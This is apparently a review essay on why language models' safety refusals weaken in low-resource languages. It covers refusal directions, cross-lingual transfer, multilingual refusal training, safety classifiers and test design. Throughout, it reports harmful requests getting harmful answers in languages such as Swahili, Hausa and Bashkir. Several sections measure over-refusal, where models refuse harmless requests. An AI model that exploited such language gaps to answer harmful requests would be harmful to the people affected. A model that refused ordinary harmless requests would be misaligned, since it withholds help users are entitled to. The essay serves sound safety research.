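Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, argue that failure to understand the language isn't the main problem. They show a model that answers a general-knowledge question correctly and then gives an unsafe reply to a harmful request in the same language. This is weak evidence, because a model can know the words in an easy factual question but not those in a request for help with fraud.

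Refusals in English may also depend less on understanding than they appear to. *TukaBench* (2026), a test of English and African languages, found that models often refused close to half of the harmless requests. It attributes this to models reacting to alarming words instead of the meaning of the whole sentence. If so, a model could refuse a request in English because of one or two words and miss their equivalents in Igbo, even if it understood the rest.

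### The refusal direction

To find out whether a model registers harm that its reply doesn't reflect, researchers compare its hidden states. At a chosen layer, they average the hidden states at the end of many harmful requests, do the same for harmless requests, and subtract:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result, $r$, is the refusal direction. A new request with hidden state $h$ gets the score $r \cdot h$, which increases as $h$ moves towards the harmful side.

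Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, averaging $(5, 2)$ for harmful English requests and $(1, 2)$ for harmless ones. The refusal direction is then $(4, 0)$, and the two averages score 20 and 4. A harmful Swahili request at $(2, 6)$ scores only 8, much closer to the harmless average. Its second number is unusual but doesn't affect the score, because the refusal direction is zero there.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that languages in which a model's refusals work largely share this direction.

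The name is slightly misleading because, in English, the harmful requests are also the ones that the model refuses, so the difference mixes recognition of harm with preparation to refuse. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, call essentially the same quantity a harmfulness direction. Recognition and refusal can also be represented separately. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the refusal direction was almost at right angles to the direction that marks harm at every layer of Sarvam-30B, a larger model for English and the major Indian languages. A low score can therefore mean that the model failed to recognize harm or failed to prepare a refusal.

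### How well models separate harmful from harmless requests

Wang and colleagues argue that refusals fail in other languages because the model doesn't clearly separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They measured this with the silhouette score. For each request, let $a$ be the average distance from its hidden state to the others in its own group and $b$ the average distance to those in the other group. Its score is

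$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and the score for a language is the average over all its requests. A score near 1 means two tight groups far apart, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap. Ivanova calculated it for Qwen2.5-14B.

| Language | Silhouette score |
|---|---|
| English | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 0.046 |

Roughly speaking, a typical English request was 36% closer to its own group than to the other, while a typical Bashkir request was only 5% closer. The order of the languages matches the order of their compliance rates, except that Tajik and Bashkir are swapped.

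Higher scores don't go with more reliable refusals in every model. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Yoruba scored higher than German in both Llama 3.1 8B (0.32 against 0.22) and Qwen2.5-7B (0.29 against 0.24), although both models refused far more reliably in German. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the tight bunching of the harmful Yoruba requests, which raises the score even if those requests aren't far from the harmless ones. If so, a high score doesn't show that a model can tell the two groups apart.

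Mistranslation could also produce low scores, because a harmful request softened in translation should have a hidden state closer to those of harmless requests. Bashkir had the lowest score, and Ivanova trusted its translations least.

Ivanova measured every language at layer 30, which worked best for English. But Bashkir's refusal direction most resembled the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and Tajik's at around layers 20 to 25, so the model may separate harmful requests in these languages from harmless ones better at other layers.

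The silhouette score can also be low when harmful and harmless requests are easy to tell apart, because it counts distance in every dimension. Suppose each hidden state has 100 numbers, each varying randomly by about one unit, and harmful requests average three units higher than harmless ones in just one of those numbers. The silhouette score is only about 0.02, but that one number is higher for a random harmful request than for a random harmless one 98% of the time.

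### Harm that the model registers but doesn't act on

Aziz and colleagues looked for this kind of signal across 23 languages in three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B). They calculated one direction from ten languages with plenty of text, then tested how well it ranked requests in the others. In most languages, a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, and even the worst results were well above the 50% expected from guessing. Yet the models refused only 43.9% of harmful requests in the six languages with the least text, compared with 87.9% in the ten with the most.

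Harmful requests scored lower in the low-resource languages. For example, a model might refuse any request scoring above 5. If harmful requests score about 8 in English and 4 in Swahili, and harmless ones about 1 and 0, the model scores harmful requests higher than harmless ones in both languages but refuses them only in English.

This shows that the hidden states contain information about harm, but not that the model uses it. Aziz and colleagues therefore strengthened the signal, and the models refused more of the harmful requests in low-resource languages. Ivanova did something similar with the English direction in Qwen2.5-14B, and compliance fell to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. These experiments are better evidence of a cause than any correlation between scores and refusals. They also suggest that a weak signal isn't the only problem in Bashkir and Tajik.

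Models seem to fail at different points. Aziz and colleagues used a classifier to decide which requests needed a stronger signal. Of the harmful requests that Qwen still answered, the classifier had correctly flagged 67.8%, so strengthening the signal had not been enough for those. For Gemma, the classifier had correctly flagged only 6.3% and missed nearly all the rest. Qwen therefore seems to fail mostly after the harm has been detected, and Gemma mostly because the harm is hard to detect.

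The test may have made harm look easier to detect than it is. Because the harmless requests came from a general collection of instructions, many differed from the harmful ones in subject as well as intent. A harder test would compare a request for help stealing a PIN with a request for advice on protecting one.

### The English signal in four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) argue most strongly against a shared safety mechanism in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They took an existing English set of questions that models should decline, translated it into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili with Google Translate, and had native speakers correct the results. Native speakers then rewrote each question as people in their communities would ask it, so every question has a literal version and a localised version.

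They tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B at layer 16. For each language $\ell$, they calculated the average difference between harmful and harmless requests, $r_\ell$, and measured how much of the English refusal direction it contained:

$$\text{retained signal} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

The result is 100% if the difference is the same as in English and 0% if the two differences are at right angles. A negative result means that harmful requests lie, on average, slightly towards the side where harmless requests lie in English.

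For literal Swahili requests in Llama, the fraction is 4.73 divided by 17.32, or 27.3%. For literal Hausa requests in Qwen2.5, it is 3.03 divided by 311.94, or 1.0%. Qwen's denominator is much larger because its hidden states contain larger numbers. The division adjusts for this difference in scale, which makes the two models comparable.

| Language | Mistral, literal | Mistral, localised | Llama, literal | Llama, localised | Qwen2.5, literal | Qwen2.5, localised |
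|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | 1.9% | −7.4% | −7.6% | −1.2% | 0.5% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −2.9% | −1.6% | −3.7% | 1.0% | −2.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | −7.7% | 27.3% | 27.7% | −1.1% | −2.3% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 2.4% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 6.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10%. Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models have no fully universal representation of harm, and that safety mostly depends on representations specific to each language.

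The retained signal is the cosine of the angle between $r_{\text{en}}$ and $r_\ell$, multiplied by the length of $r_\ell$ as a fraction of the length of $r_{\text{en}}$. In Llama, the cosine for literal Swahili was 0.46, and the Swahili difference was about 59% as long as the English one. In Qwen2.5, the cosine for literal Hausa was only 0.03, and the Hausa difference was about 30% as long as the English one. Harmful and harmless Hausa requests therefore still differ inside Qwen2.5, but almost entirely in a direction unrelated to the English one.

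Some of that may come from the test itself. The harmful requests matched across languages, but the harmless ones came from different sources: a set of safety prompts for English, a collection of translated sentences for Twi, and sets of general instructions for the other languages. Each difference therefore includes whatever else distinguishes the sources, such as subject, length, or whether the text is a question. This could turn $r_\ell$ away from $r_{\text{en}}$ even if the model represented harm identically in both languages.

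It could also explain the conflict with Aziz and colleagues, who tested Swahili and Amharic in two of the same models. Rankings can still be good with a retained signal of 1% if harmful requests score slightly but consistently higher than harmless ones. A negative signal is much harder to reconcile with good rankings, since it means that harmful requests score lower on average. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same harmless requests in every language, and measured Llama at layer 10 and Qwen at layer 15, where their direction most influenced refusals. I would therefore trust their result more on whether information about harm is present. However, native speakers corrected Oppong and colleagues' translations, so mistranslation is unlikely to explain the weak signal in that study.

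### Local wording and missing refusals

In ten of the twelve comparisons, the localised requests retained less of the signal than the literal ones, but never by more than 3.2 percentage points. In most cases the literal requests retained almost no signal, so localisation could not reduce it much further. Swahili in Llama is the most informative comparison because it had a real signal, and localisation made almost no difference to it.

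This gives little support to the idea that refusals fail because safety training missed local wording. But the test wasn't strong. In one Swahili pair, localisation only replaced *bandia* with *feki*, both of which mean "fake". And all the requests in the main comparison came from an English list of harms. To find out whether safety training missed harms that are common in Ghana or Tanzania, researchers need requests that people there wrote themselves. Oppong and colleagues included some community-written English prompts, which they adapted to Twi and Ghanaian settings, but they acknowledge there were too few for strong conclusions.

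Missing topics can't be the whole explanation. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) found that training refusals only in English was not enough for other European languages, even for the same categories of harm.

Oppong and colleagues also estimated how likely the models were to produce standard refusal phrases. The average probability was 1.05% for literal requests and 1.15% for localised ones. They take this to mean that the models fail to begin a refusal in more than 98.8% of cases. Like Faruna's phrase count, this measure misses refusals that are worded differently, so it overstates the failure. Aziz and colleagues used another model to judge whole replies and found that Llama refused 38.6% of harmful requests in Swahili and Qwen2.5 refused 22.9%.

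The phrase probabilities don't follow the retained signal either. For literal requests, the probability was highest in Hausa, at 3.57%, although Hausa retained almost none of the English signal. In Swahili it was 0.22%. These figures are averages over the models, so they can't show whether Llama did better in Swahili than the other models did.

The replies suggest that the models often didn't understand the requests. Qwen2.5 answered some Twi requests in French, apparently taking them for Wolof, and an Amharic one in Chinese. Oppong and colleagues cite a Swahili reply from Mistral as a case where a model clearly understood a harmful request and complied. But in their note on the same example, they write that Mistral failed to understand the literal version and had only a limited understanding of the localised one.

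### Universal or language-bound?

Wang and colleagues, who call the refusal direction universal, mostly tested different kinds of languages from Oppong and colleagues, who seem to contradict them. Wang and colleagues limit their claim to languages in which refusals work, and warn that it may not extend to languages with extremely little data. Developers of models the size that Oppong and colleagues tested don't explicitly train them to refuse in African languages.

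Ivanova's results fall between the two positions, and she concludes that universality is a matter of degree. The directions she calculated from English and Belarusian influenced refusals in nearly every language she tested. Those from Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect, even in those two languages. At layer 30, the Belarusian direction was close to the English one, while the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it.

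*Minionese* (2026) suggests that refusals weaken because they depend on essentially one direction across languages, which prompts in weaker languages activate too little. In Qwen, the margin between harmful and harmless requests along that direction was 9.7 in English and 5.3 across languages. In Llama, it fell from 2.8 to 0.75.

I find this the most plausible reading, but Ivanova's experiment doesn't prove it. Her model refused only 8% of harmful requests in Tajik, so a direction calculated from Tajik almost certainly contains little about refusal. We therefore can't tell from its failure in other languages whether Tajik has a separate refusal mechanism or none. The evidence for the intermediate case also comes only from Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian. Qwen models refuse fairly reliably in Russian, so the Belarusian results may reflect that relationship more than the amount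 of Belarusian text.

Some models may also tie safety to language more closely than others. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, compared the features most associated with harmful replies to those most associated with the prompt's language. In the last third of the layers, the average similarity between the two sets was 0.30 in Llama, 0.34 in Qwen, and between 0.08 and 0.13 in Gemma, where 1 would mean identical directions. When they altered the harm features to make replies to Hindi prompts safer, Llama and Qwen also wrote much less Hindi, while Gemma mostly continued to write in Hindi.

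Of the three models, Gemma also refuses most reliably in low-resource languages, as we would expect if language-bound features hinder transfer. But three models are too few to establish this, and Upadhyaya and Sikdar used features from a different source for Gemma, which could explain some of the difference. None of the eight languages they studied has very little text.

Their work suggests where transfer might fail. Languages shared safety features most in the middle layers of Llama and Gemma, but the safety signals were strongest in the late layers. A model could therefore recognise harm using features that many languages share, then lose the signal as it prepares a reply in one of them. However, the paper is inconsistent about whether the features for harm or for safe replies are more language-specific. In its results, harm features become more language-specific in the middle layers while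 features for safe replies become less so, but its discussion describes the features for safe replies as the more language-specific in Llama and Qwen.

Miao and colleagues found shared components too. They identified neurons that matter more for refusals than for ordinary answers, and traced the connections between these neurons from layer to layer. Refusals were more reliable in languages that shared more of these connections with English. Their experiments confirm that the connections contribute to refusals but don't explain why some languages have fewer. If a model has learned few refusals in Swahili, a search for the neurons behind Swahili refusals will find fewer of them.

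### Larger and closed models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models probably misunderstand fewer requests, so their remaining failures are more likely to come from not detecting harm, or from detecting it and not refusing. Nobody can infer the share of each type of failure in larger models from a small one, especially since Qwen and Gemma already differ at similar sizes.

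Outside researchers can't inspect the hidden states of closed models such as Claude and Gemini, but they can narrow down why refusals weaken. In separate conversations, they can ask the model to restate each request, to judge whether it is harmful, and to respond to it. If the model restates a Yoruba request correctly and calls it harmful but still answers it, the failure comes after the model recognizes the harm. If it restates the request correctly but calls it harmless, it has missed the harm.

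## Training refusals in more languages

If refusals trained in English transfer too weakly to Latvian or Yoruba, the obvious remedy is to train refusals in those languages too. Developers can train the whole model on refusals in many languages, or adjust only the components that languages share. They can also leave the model unchanged and screen requests and answers with a separate classifier.

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests, so each remedy also needs a test of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The most informative tests use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to replace a forgotten PIN. Few of these tests exist outside English. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) notes that over-refusal remains underexplored even in mid-resource European languages. OR-Bench, a set of 80,000 harmless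 requests that look harmful, originally came with a program that could detect refusals only in English. A low over-refusal rate doesn't mean that users got help, because off-target answers don't count as refusals. In *TukaBench*, harmless requests in African languages produced more off-target answers than the same requests in English.

### Refusals in twelve European languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues built RefusEU, a collection of harmful requests in English, German, Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. Each request comes with a refusal and a harmful answer, all written by language models. They used DPO, the method that Li and colleagues applied to toxic text, to make the refusals more probable than the harmful answers. They started from versions of Llama 3.1 that no longer refused most harmful requests, so that later refusals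 would come mainly from the new training.

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. The better-resourced languages are the first six in the list above, and the less-resourced ones are the other six.

| Training data | Examples | 8B, better-resourced | 8B, less-resourced | 70B, better-resourced | 70B, less-resourced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
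| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six better-resourced languages | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Meta's own safety training | Not comparable | 2.0 | 18.5 | 1.6 | 4.4 |

Training on English examples alone removed most of the harmful answers in every language, but the larger model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. Training on all twelve languages reduced these rates to 1.5% and 0.7%. Some of that improvement could come from the size of the twelve-language set, which had twelve times as many examples as the English-only set.

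English-only training did better than training on all twelve languages for the smaller model. The study's text describes the twelve-language data as best for both models, but its figures support this only for the larger one. The language of the replies probably explains the difference. The larger model almost always replied in the language of the question. The smaller one did this far less often after English-only training, with drops of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English counts as safe, so the smaller model could score well by refusing in English. The larger model kept answering Slovenian questions in Slovenian, where its new refusals were weaker.

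Krasnodębska and colleagues also note that making small models reply in the user's language can reduce safety. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was the safest of the existing models they tested, giving harmful answers to at most 2% of requests, and it almost always refused with the same short English sentence. That sentence is an adequate reply to someone seeking help with fraud, but RefusEU also covers suicide and self-harm. A Latvian speaker in distress needs a reply in Latvian that explains where to find help.

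Transfer was also much stronger from English than to English. Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the smaller model on one language at a time, with the same number of examples in each. The model gave harmful answers to 6.2% of Latvian requests after training in English, compared with 35.0% of English requests after training in Latvian. Transfer was stronger between related languages. For example, the rate of harmful answers was 3.9% in Polish after training in Czech, and 5.6% in Czech after training in Polish.

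The training reduced other abilities only slightly. After training on all twelve languages, average scores on Global-MMLU fell by about 0.3 points in the smaller model and 0.2 in the larger one. On short writing tasks, the smaller model lost more fluency and accuracy in the less-resourced languages than in the others.

Over-refusal is the main uncertainty. Every request in RefusEU is harmful and every preferred answer is a refusal, so the data has no examples of when to help. The exam scores show that the models still answered ordinary questions, but exam questions don't resemble harmful requests. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested a public version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on RefusEU and found almost no harmful answers in English or nine other languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which are not in RefusEU. This could mean that refusals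 learned in European languages transfer well to others, or that the model had begun to refuse anything that sounds alarming.

### Matched requests from templates

Neuwinger and colleagues address this by generating harmful and harmless requests from the same sentence. A model replaces the words that make an English request harmful with labelled blanks, translates the resulting template, and fills the blanks in the new language. The earlier request about the neighbour, for instance, could become "Write a text message that gets my neighbour to tell me her ___". Filling the blank with "PIN" makes the request harmful, while "chapati recipe" makes it harmless. A localised version could name the mobile-money service that local people use. Other models check that each version makes sense and is as harmful or harmless as intended.

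The collection, MSafeTemp, contains over a million requests. Its training part was built from 2,000 English requests and covers 44 languages, and its main test was built from another 200 and covers 60. Neuwinger and colleagues first trained models on refusals of the harmful requests, answers to the harmless ones and a large amount of general instruction data. They then had each model generate several replies and used DPO to train it to favour the better ones. In the DPO stage for the first version of Apertus, 91% of the preference pairs trained the model to answer a harmless request, and only 9% trained it to refuse a harmful one.

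| Model | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | School mathematics in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2% → 72.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |

Both versions of Apertus became safer and more helpful on this test. Llama became much safer with little extra over-refusal, while Olmo started to refuse about one harmless request in five. Llama had refused 14.1% of harmless requests after the first stage of training, so the second stage mattered a lot. Many of these refusals were partial or hedged, according to a check with a different judge.

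The measured over-refusal rate also depends on the test. On OR-Bench, which is in English and doesn't use the templates, Llama's refusals rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. Neuwinger and colleagues estimate that about 20% of OR-Bench's supposedly harmless requests are harmful, so some of that increase may be correct behaviour. Some of their own harmless requests also seem to be mislabelled. Safety experts who read 600 items in languages they knew well agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. The over-refusal rates in the table are therefore probably too high.

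The loss of mathematical skill is large, but Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general instruction data caused it, not the refusals. Their results from another experiment support this. They started from the pretrained version of Apertus 1.5 instead of the finished one, and its mathematics score fell from 67.6% to 58.0% after the first stage with the full mixture, but only to 66.8% with the safety data alone. A developer with better general data might therefore avoid most of the loss.

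Sixteen of the test languages were missing from the training data. The next table gives the average percentage of harmful answers before and after both stages of training.

| Model | 43 trained languages | 16 untrained languages |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2 → 1.1 | 11.0 → 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 → 2.0 | 16.0 → 2.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3 → 2.8 | 15.1 → 3.3 |

On average, the untrained languages gained almost as much as the trained ones, but many of them have a close relative in the training data. Bosnian, for example, is nearly the same language as Croatian and Serbian, and Galician is close to Portuguese. Zulu and Hausa are better tests of transfer to distant languages, and their results were mixed. Apertus's rate fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa, whereas in Yoruba, which was in the training data, it fell from 26.7% to 1.2%. Llama improved more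 in Zulu, from 26.9% to 6.4%.

Including a language in the training data doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Olmo's rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though Amharic was one of the 44 languages. Perhaps Olmo's Amharic was so poor before the training that few of its answers were usable, and the training improved its Amharic more than its refusals.

### Training only the shared components

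Miao and colleagues trained less than 1% of the parameters, which they chose using the connections they had traced between refusal neurons. To find these neurons, they scored how much each neuron contributed to refusing 802 harmful requests and to answering 1,000 ordinary ones. In each layer, they took the top 3% for refusals and dropped any that were also in the top 3% for ordinary answers. They repeated this for each language.

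They then looked for connections between the remaining neurons in neighbouring layers. One sign of a connection is that two neurons tend to be active on the same requests. If neurons $i$ and $j$ are active on shares $p_i$ and $p_j$ of the harmful requests, and both are active on a share $p_{ij}$, the correlation between them is

$$\phi = \frac{p_{ij} - p_i p_j}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}}$$

If each neuron in a pair is active on 40% of harmful requests, both would be active on 16% by chance. If both are actually active on 30%, $\phi = 0.14/0.24$, or about 0.58. Miao and colleagues kept pairs that were clearly more correlated on harmful requests than on ordinary ones. They also kept pairs where resetting the first neuron to its usual value on ordinary requests changed the second more than a similar change to a random neuron would. A connection counts as shared if the search finds it in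 both English and the other language.

Finally, they trained the parameters behind the English connections on harmful requests and refusals, in English and in translation. Their first-order calculation of the effect on another language, here Swahili, explains why they used both. Let $g_{\text{en}}$ and $g_{\text{sw}}$ be the directions in which the shared parameters would have to move to increase the error on English and Swahili refusals fastest. A small training step of size $\eta$ then changes the Swahili error by about

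$$-\eta\left(g_{\text{sw}} \cdot g_{\text{en}} + \alpha\,\lVert g_{\text{sw}} \rVert^2\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of Swahili in the training data. The first term is the help that Swahili gets from English, which disappears if the two directions are at right angles. The second comes from the Swahili examples themselves and can never make matters worse. With English data alone, $\alpha$ is zero and everything depends on how well the two languages agree.

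For Gemma 2 9B, they agreed well. On MultiJail, a test of 315 harmful requests in each language, Gemma's average rate of harmful answers fell from 12.3% to 3.9% after training on English data alone and to 2.3% after training on mixed data. With mixed data, Llama 3.1 8B's average rate fell from 34.9% to 4.6%, its Swahili rate from 37.8% to 5.7%, and its Bengali rate from 49.5% to 10.8%.

To test transfer to new languages, Miao and colleagues removed one language at a time from Gemma's training data and then tested the model in it. The average rate for the five languages they removed fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. Nepali improved from 13.7% to 2.9%, but Bengali only from 13.0% to 7.3%. (Elsewhere the paper gives Gemma's original rate in Bengali as 20.3%, so the exact size of these gains is uncertain.)

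It is less clear that choosing the right components matters. Miao and colleagues compared their method with training an equally large random set of connections, training every parameter, and LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to a model. The table shows harmful answers on MultiJail, averaged over twelve languages.

| What they trained | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9% | 31.9% |
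| Random connections | 9.6% | 9.0% |
| Every parameter | 8.7% | 8.9% |
| LoRA additions | 2.5% | 5.9% |
| Selected connections | 2.5% | 5.0% |

In Llama, training random connections produced most of the improvement, so most of it must have come from the training data. In Gemma, training the selected connections worked far better than training random ones but no better than LoRA, which is simpler to use. The comparison isn't entirely fair to LoRA or to training every parameter, because those runs used a higher learning rate and more passes through the data. The selected connections had their biggest advantage in Qwen3-8B, but the paper gives conflicting starting figures for that model.

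The better argument for this method is that it does little damage. Llama's score on MGSM, a multilingual test of school mathematics, went from 40.7% to 40.9%. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that look harmful, refusals fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen. But XSTest is in English, and the method changes refusals most in other languages. The models refused under 1% of multilingual exam questions, so they don't refuse everything in other languages, but they could still refuse harmless questions that look harmful, such as a Swahili question about a lost PIN.

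These results can't be ranked directly against those from the template data, even where the studies used the same model and test. For Llama 3.1 8B before any extra training, Miao and colleagues report harmful answers to 14.6% of MultiJail's English requests, while Neuwinger and colleagues report 1.6%. This ninefold difference is larger than most differences between the remedies. The two studies used different judges, and perhaps different settings for generating replies.

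### Classifiers around the model

A classifier is a separate program that labels a request or an answer as safe or unsafe. It doesn't change the model, so it can't reduce the model's skill in mathematics. A company can also add one to a closed model that it can't train. But the company has to run the classifier on every message, and when it mislabels a safe message as unsafe, it blocks the user just as a refusal would.

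Some classifiers read many languages directly. *CREST* (2025) groups 100 languages by how similarly a model represents them and picks one or two well-resourced languages from each group. It trains a classifier on data translated into those 13 languages and relies on transfer to cover the rest. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) instead translates its training data into 46 languages, including Swahili, Zulu, Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Somali. The instructions for the translating model specify the script and level of formality and call for text that reads like a native speaker's message. Each harmful request is paired with a similar harmless one. HaloGuard's developers hold out up to 70% of the data in the lowest-resource languages to measure how well the classifier generalises.

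The alternative is to translate each message into English and use an English classifier. Bell and colleagues (2025) found that this works better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026). This makes sense if a translation system has learned more Hausa than a multilingual safety classifier has, and the English classifier has far more examples of harm to learn from.

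Translation loses some of the evidence that a classifier needs, though. The review cites work by Shukla and colleagues (2026), who found that harms made up of several elements often change meaning in translation, so safety systems miss them. An insult may become a neutral word, or a threat may lose the local reference that made it threatening. Translation is least suitable for language like Singlish, which mixes English with words from several other languages. LionGuard 2, a classifier for Singapore, screens Singlish, and its developers found that simply translating the training data made it worse. When they trained it on local examples, it did better than commercial services across 17 tests.

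Translation into English is therefore a sensible default when a language has a usable translation system but hardly any safety data. A direct classifier is better once there are enough examples in that language, or when people mix languages in ways that translation systems handle badly.

Even a classifier with a low false-alarm rate can block many more harmless requests than harmful ones, because most requests are harmless. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of those but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. It blocks 95 harmful requests and 1,998 harmless ones, so more than 95% of the requests it blocks are harmless. If poor translation raised the false-alarm rate to 5% in one language, the classifier would block nearly 5,000 harmless requests out of every 100,000 requests in that language. SEALGuard, a classifier for Southeast Asian languages,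 improved its "defence success rate" by 48% over Meta's Llama Guard, according to Lemofouet and colleagues. A success rate against attacks doesn't measure how many harmless requests a classifier would block.

### Translated or locally written data

Nearly all of these remedies use translated data because it is cheap and lets researchers compare languages. Careful selection can reduce the amount needed. In a Hindi experiment described by Lemofouet and colleagues, 40,000 filtered preference examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

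But translated data keep any gaps in the English originals. The review describes a case in Hausa where a model recommended toxic local products as safe for people. A translated list of crimes wouldn't reveal this failure, because the user asks for nothing harmful. More refusals wouldn't fix it either, since the model needs information about the product. Other requests are harmful only in a particular place, such as those that use a regional slur. Aakanksha and colleagues (2024) had people collect and label requests in eight languages, and separated local harms from those recognised everywhere.

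The template data provide a partial test of the effect of local content. In twelve languages, Neuwinger and colleagues kept the wording of each request fixed and compared generic harmful details with local ones, such as the names of real groups or institutions. Apertus 8B gave harmful answers to 11.2% of the generic requests and 13.1% of the local ones. For a larger Olmo model, the figures were 14.0% and 13.3%. Local details made little difference to how often the two models gave harmful answers. Similarly, Oppong and colleagues found that localising requests hardly changed the signal inside the models they studied.

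Local details did seem to change which harmful requests got through. Fewer than half of the harmful behaviours that got through with either generic or local details got through with both. Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that local details expose failures that translation misses. That may be true, but replies also vary from one generic detail to another. In the same study, testing a single version of each template missed about half of the templates that could produce a harmful answer. Two sets of generic details might therefore overlap almost as little as a generic set and a local one, so the comparison needs a second generic set as a control.

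The local details also came from a model, which wrote a profile of each culture, and they were added to requests originally written in English. This is cheaper than asking people in Kano or Dar es Salaam what they worry about, but it can't replace their answers. A developer could use translated data for most of the training and pay local writers for a few hundred requests to find out what the translations miss. Those writers should supply harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because the experts who checked the template data disagreed with the harmless labels far more often than with the harmful ones. Some of the requests the experts questioned would be harmful only in certain situations, and judging that takes someone who knows how people use the language.

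## Why such abilities are hard to anticipate

Developers often can't tell in advance what a model will be able to do in each language, which makes it more important to test refusals in every one. People describe these abilities as unanticipated, which can mean that the developer didn't intend them, didn't predict them, can't explain them, or didn't notice them until someone ran a test.

| | GPT-2's French | PaLM's Bengali mathematics | InstructGPT following instructions in other languages |
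|---|---|---|---|
| Intended? | No, OpenAI had tried to remove the French | Google included Bengali text but didn't train for mathematics in it | No, the contractors mostly skipped languages they couldn't read |
| Predicted? | No, the result surprised OpenAI | Smaller models' scores gave little sign of it | Unclear, since Leike said only that the reason was unknown |
| Explained? | Partly, by leftover French and translations | Partly, by Bengali text and transfer | Not at the time, and only partly since |
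| Noticed? | When OpenAI tested translation | About six months after Google announced PaLM, once researchers had translated 250 problems | From a few examples, without a measurement |

Only GPT-2's French went directly against its developer's plans. Google trained PaLM on 124 languages, according to *Multilingual Large Language Models and Curse of Multilinguality* (2024), so it had good reason to expect the model to learn some Bengali. For safety, noticing an ability matters more than being able to explain it. A developer that knows a model can answer questions in Bengali can test its refusals in Bengali, even without understanding how it learned the language.

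### Unexamined data, poor prompts and missing tests

Developers don't know exactly what their training data contain. Half of PaLM's data was social media conversations and another 27% was filtered web pages, far too much text for anyone to read. Briakou and colleagues published their count of the translated sentences in that data a year after Google announced the model. But developers could have made a rough forecast fairly easily, because counting the text in a language would have given them a good idea of how many translated sentences the data included for that language.

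Even a direct test can miss an ability if the prompt doesn't bring it out. Briakou and colleagues asked PaLM to translate English into Farsi (Persian) with a common prompt that names both languages in English. PaLM wrote Farsi only 51.2% of the time and scored 24.7 on chrF, which measures overlap with a human translation. When the prompt gave each language's name in that language, PaLM wrote Farsi 98.3% of the time and scored 47.5, close to the 51.4 it reached with five example translations.

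The second prompt didn't help in every language. In Indonesian, it cut the score from 58.9 to 27.3 because PaLM then wrote in Indonesian only about a quarter of the time. A tester who uses one prompt for every language will therefore underestimate the model in some of them, and can't tell which without trying other prompts.

For many languages, no test exists. More than 80 million people speak the standard Iranian form of Persian, but when researchers released *ParsiNLU* (2020), a collection of Persian language tasks, they knew of no public data set for answering questions in Persian. *PARSE* (2026) describes itself as the first Persian benchmark for open-domain questions that require reasoning. MGSM covers 11 of PaLM's 124 languages, and developers' published refusal tests often cover fewer.

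### Scores that jump as models grow

Developers can train small versions of a model and extrapolate from their scores, but this fails when the small versions show no trace of an ability that the large one has. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls such abilities emergent. In the paper's examples, scores stay near chance until the model reaches a certain size, then rise well above chance.

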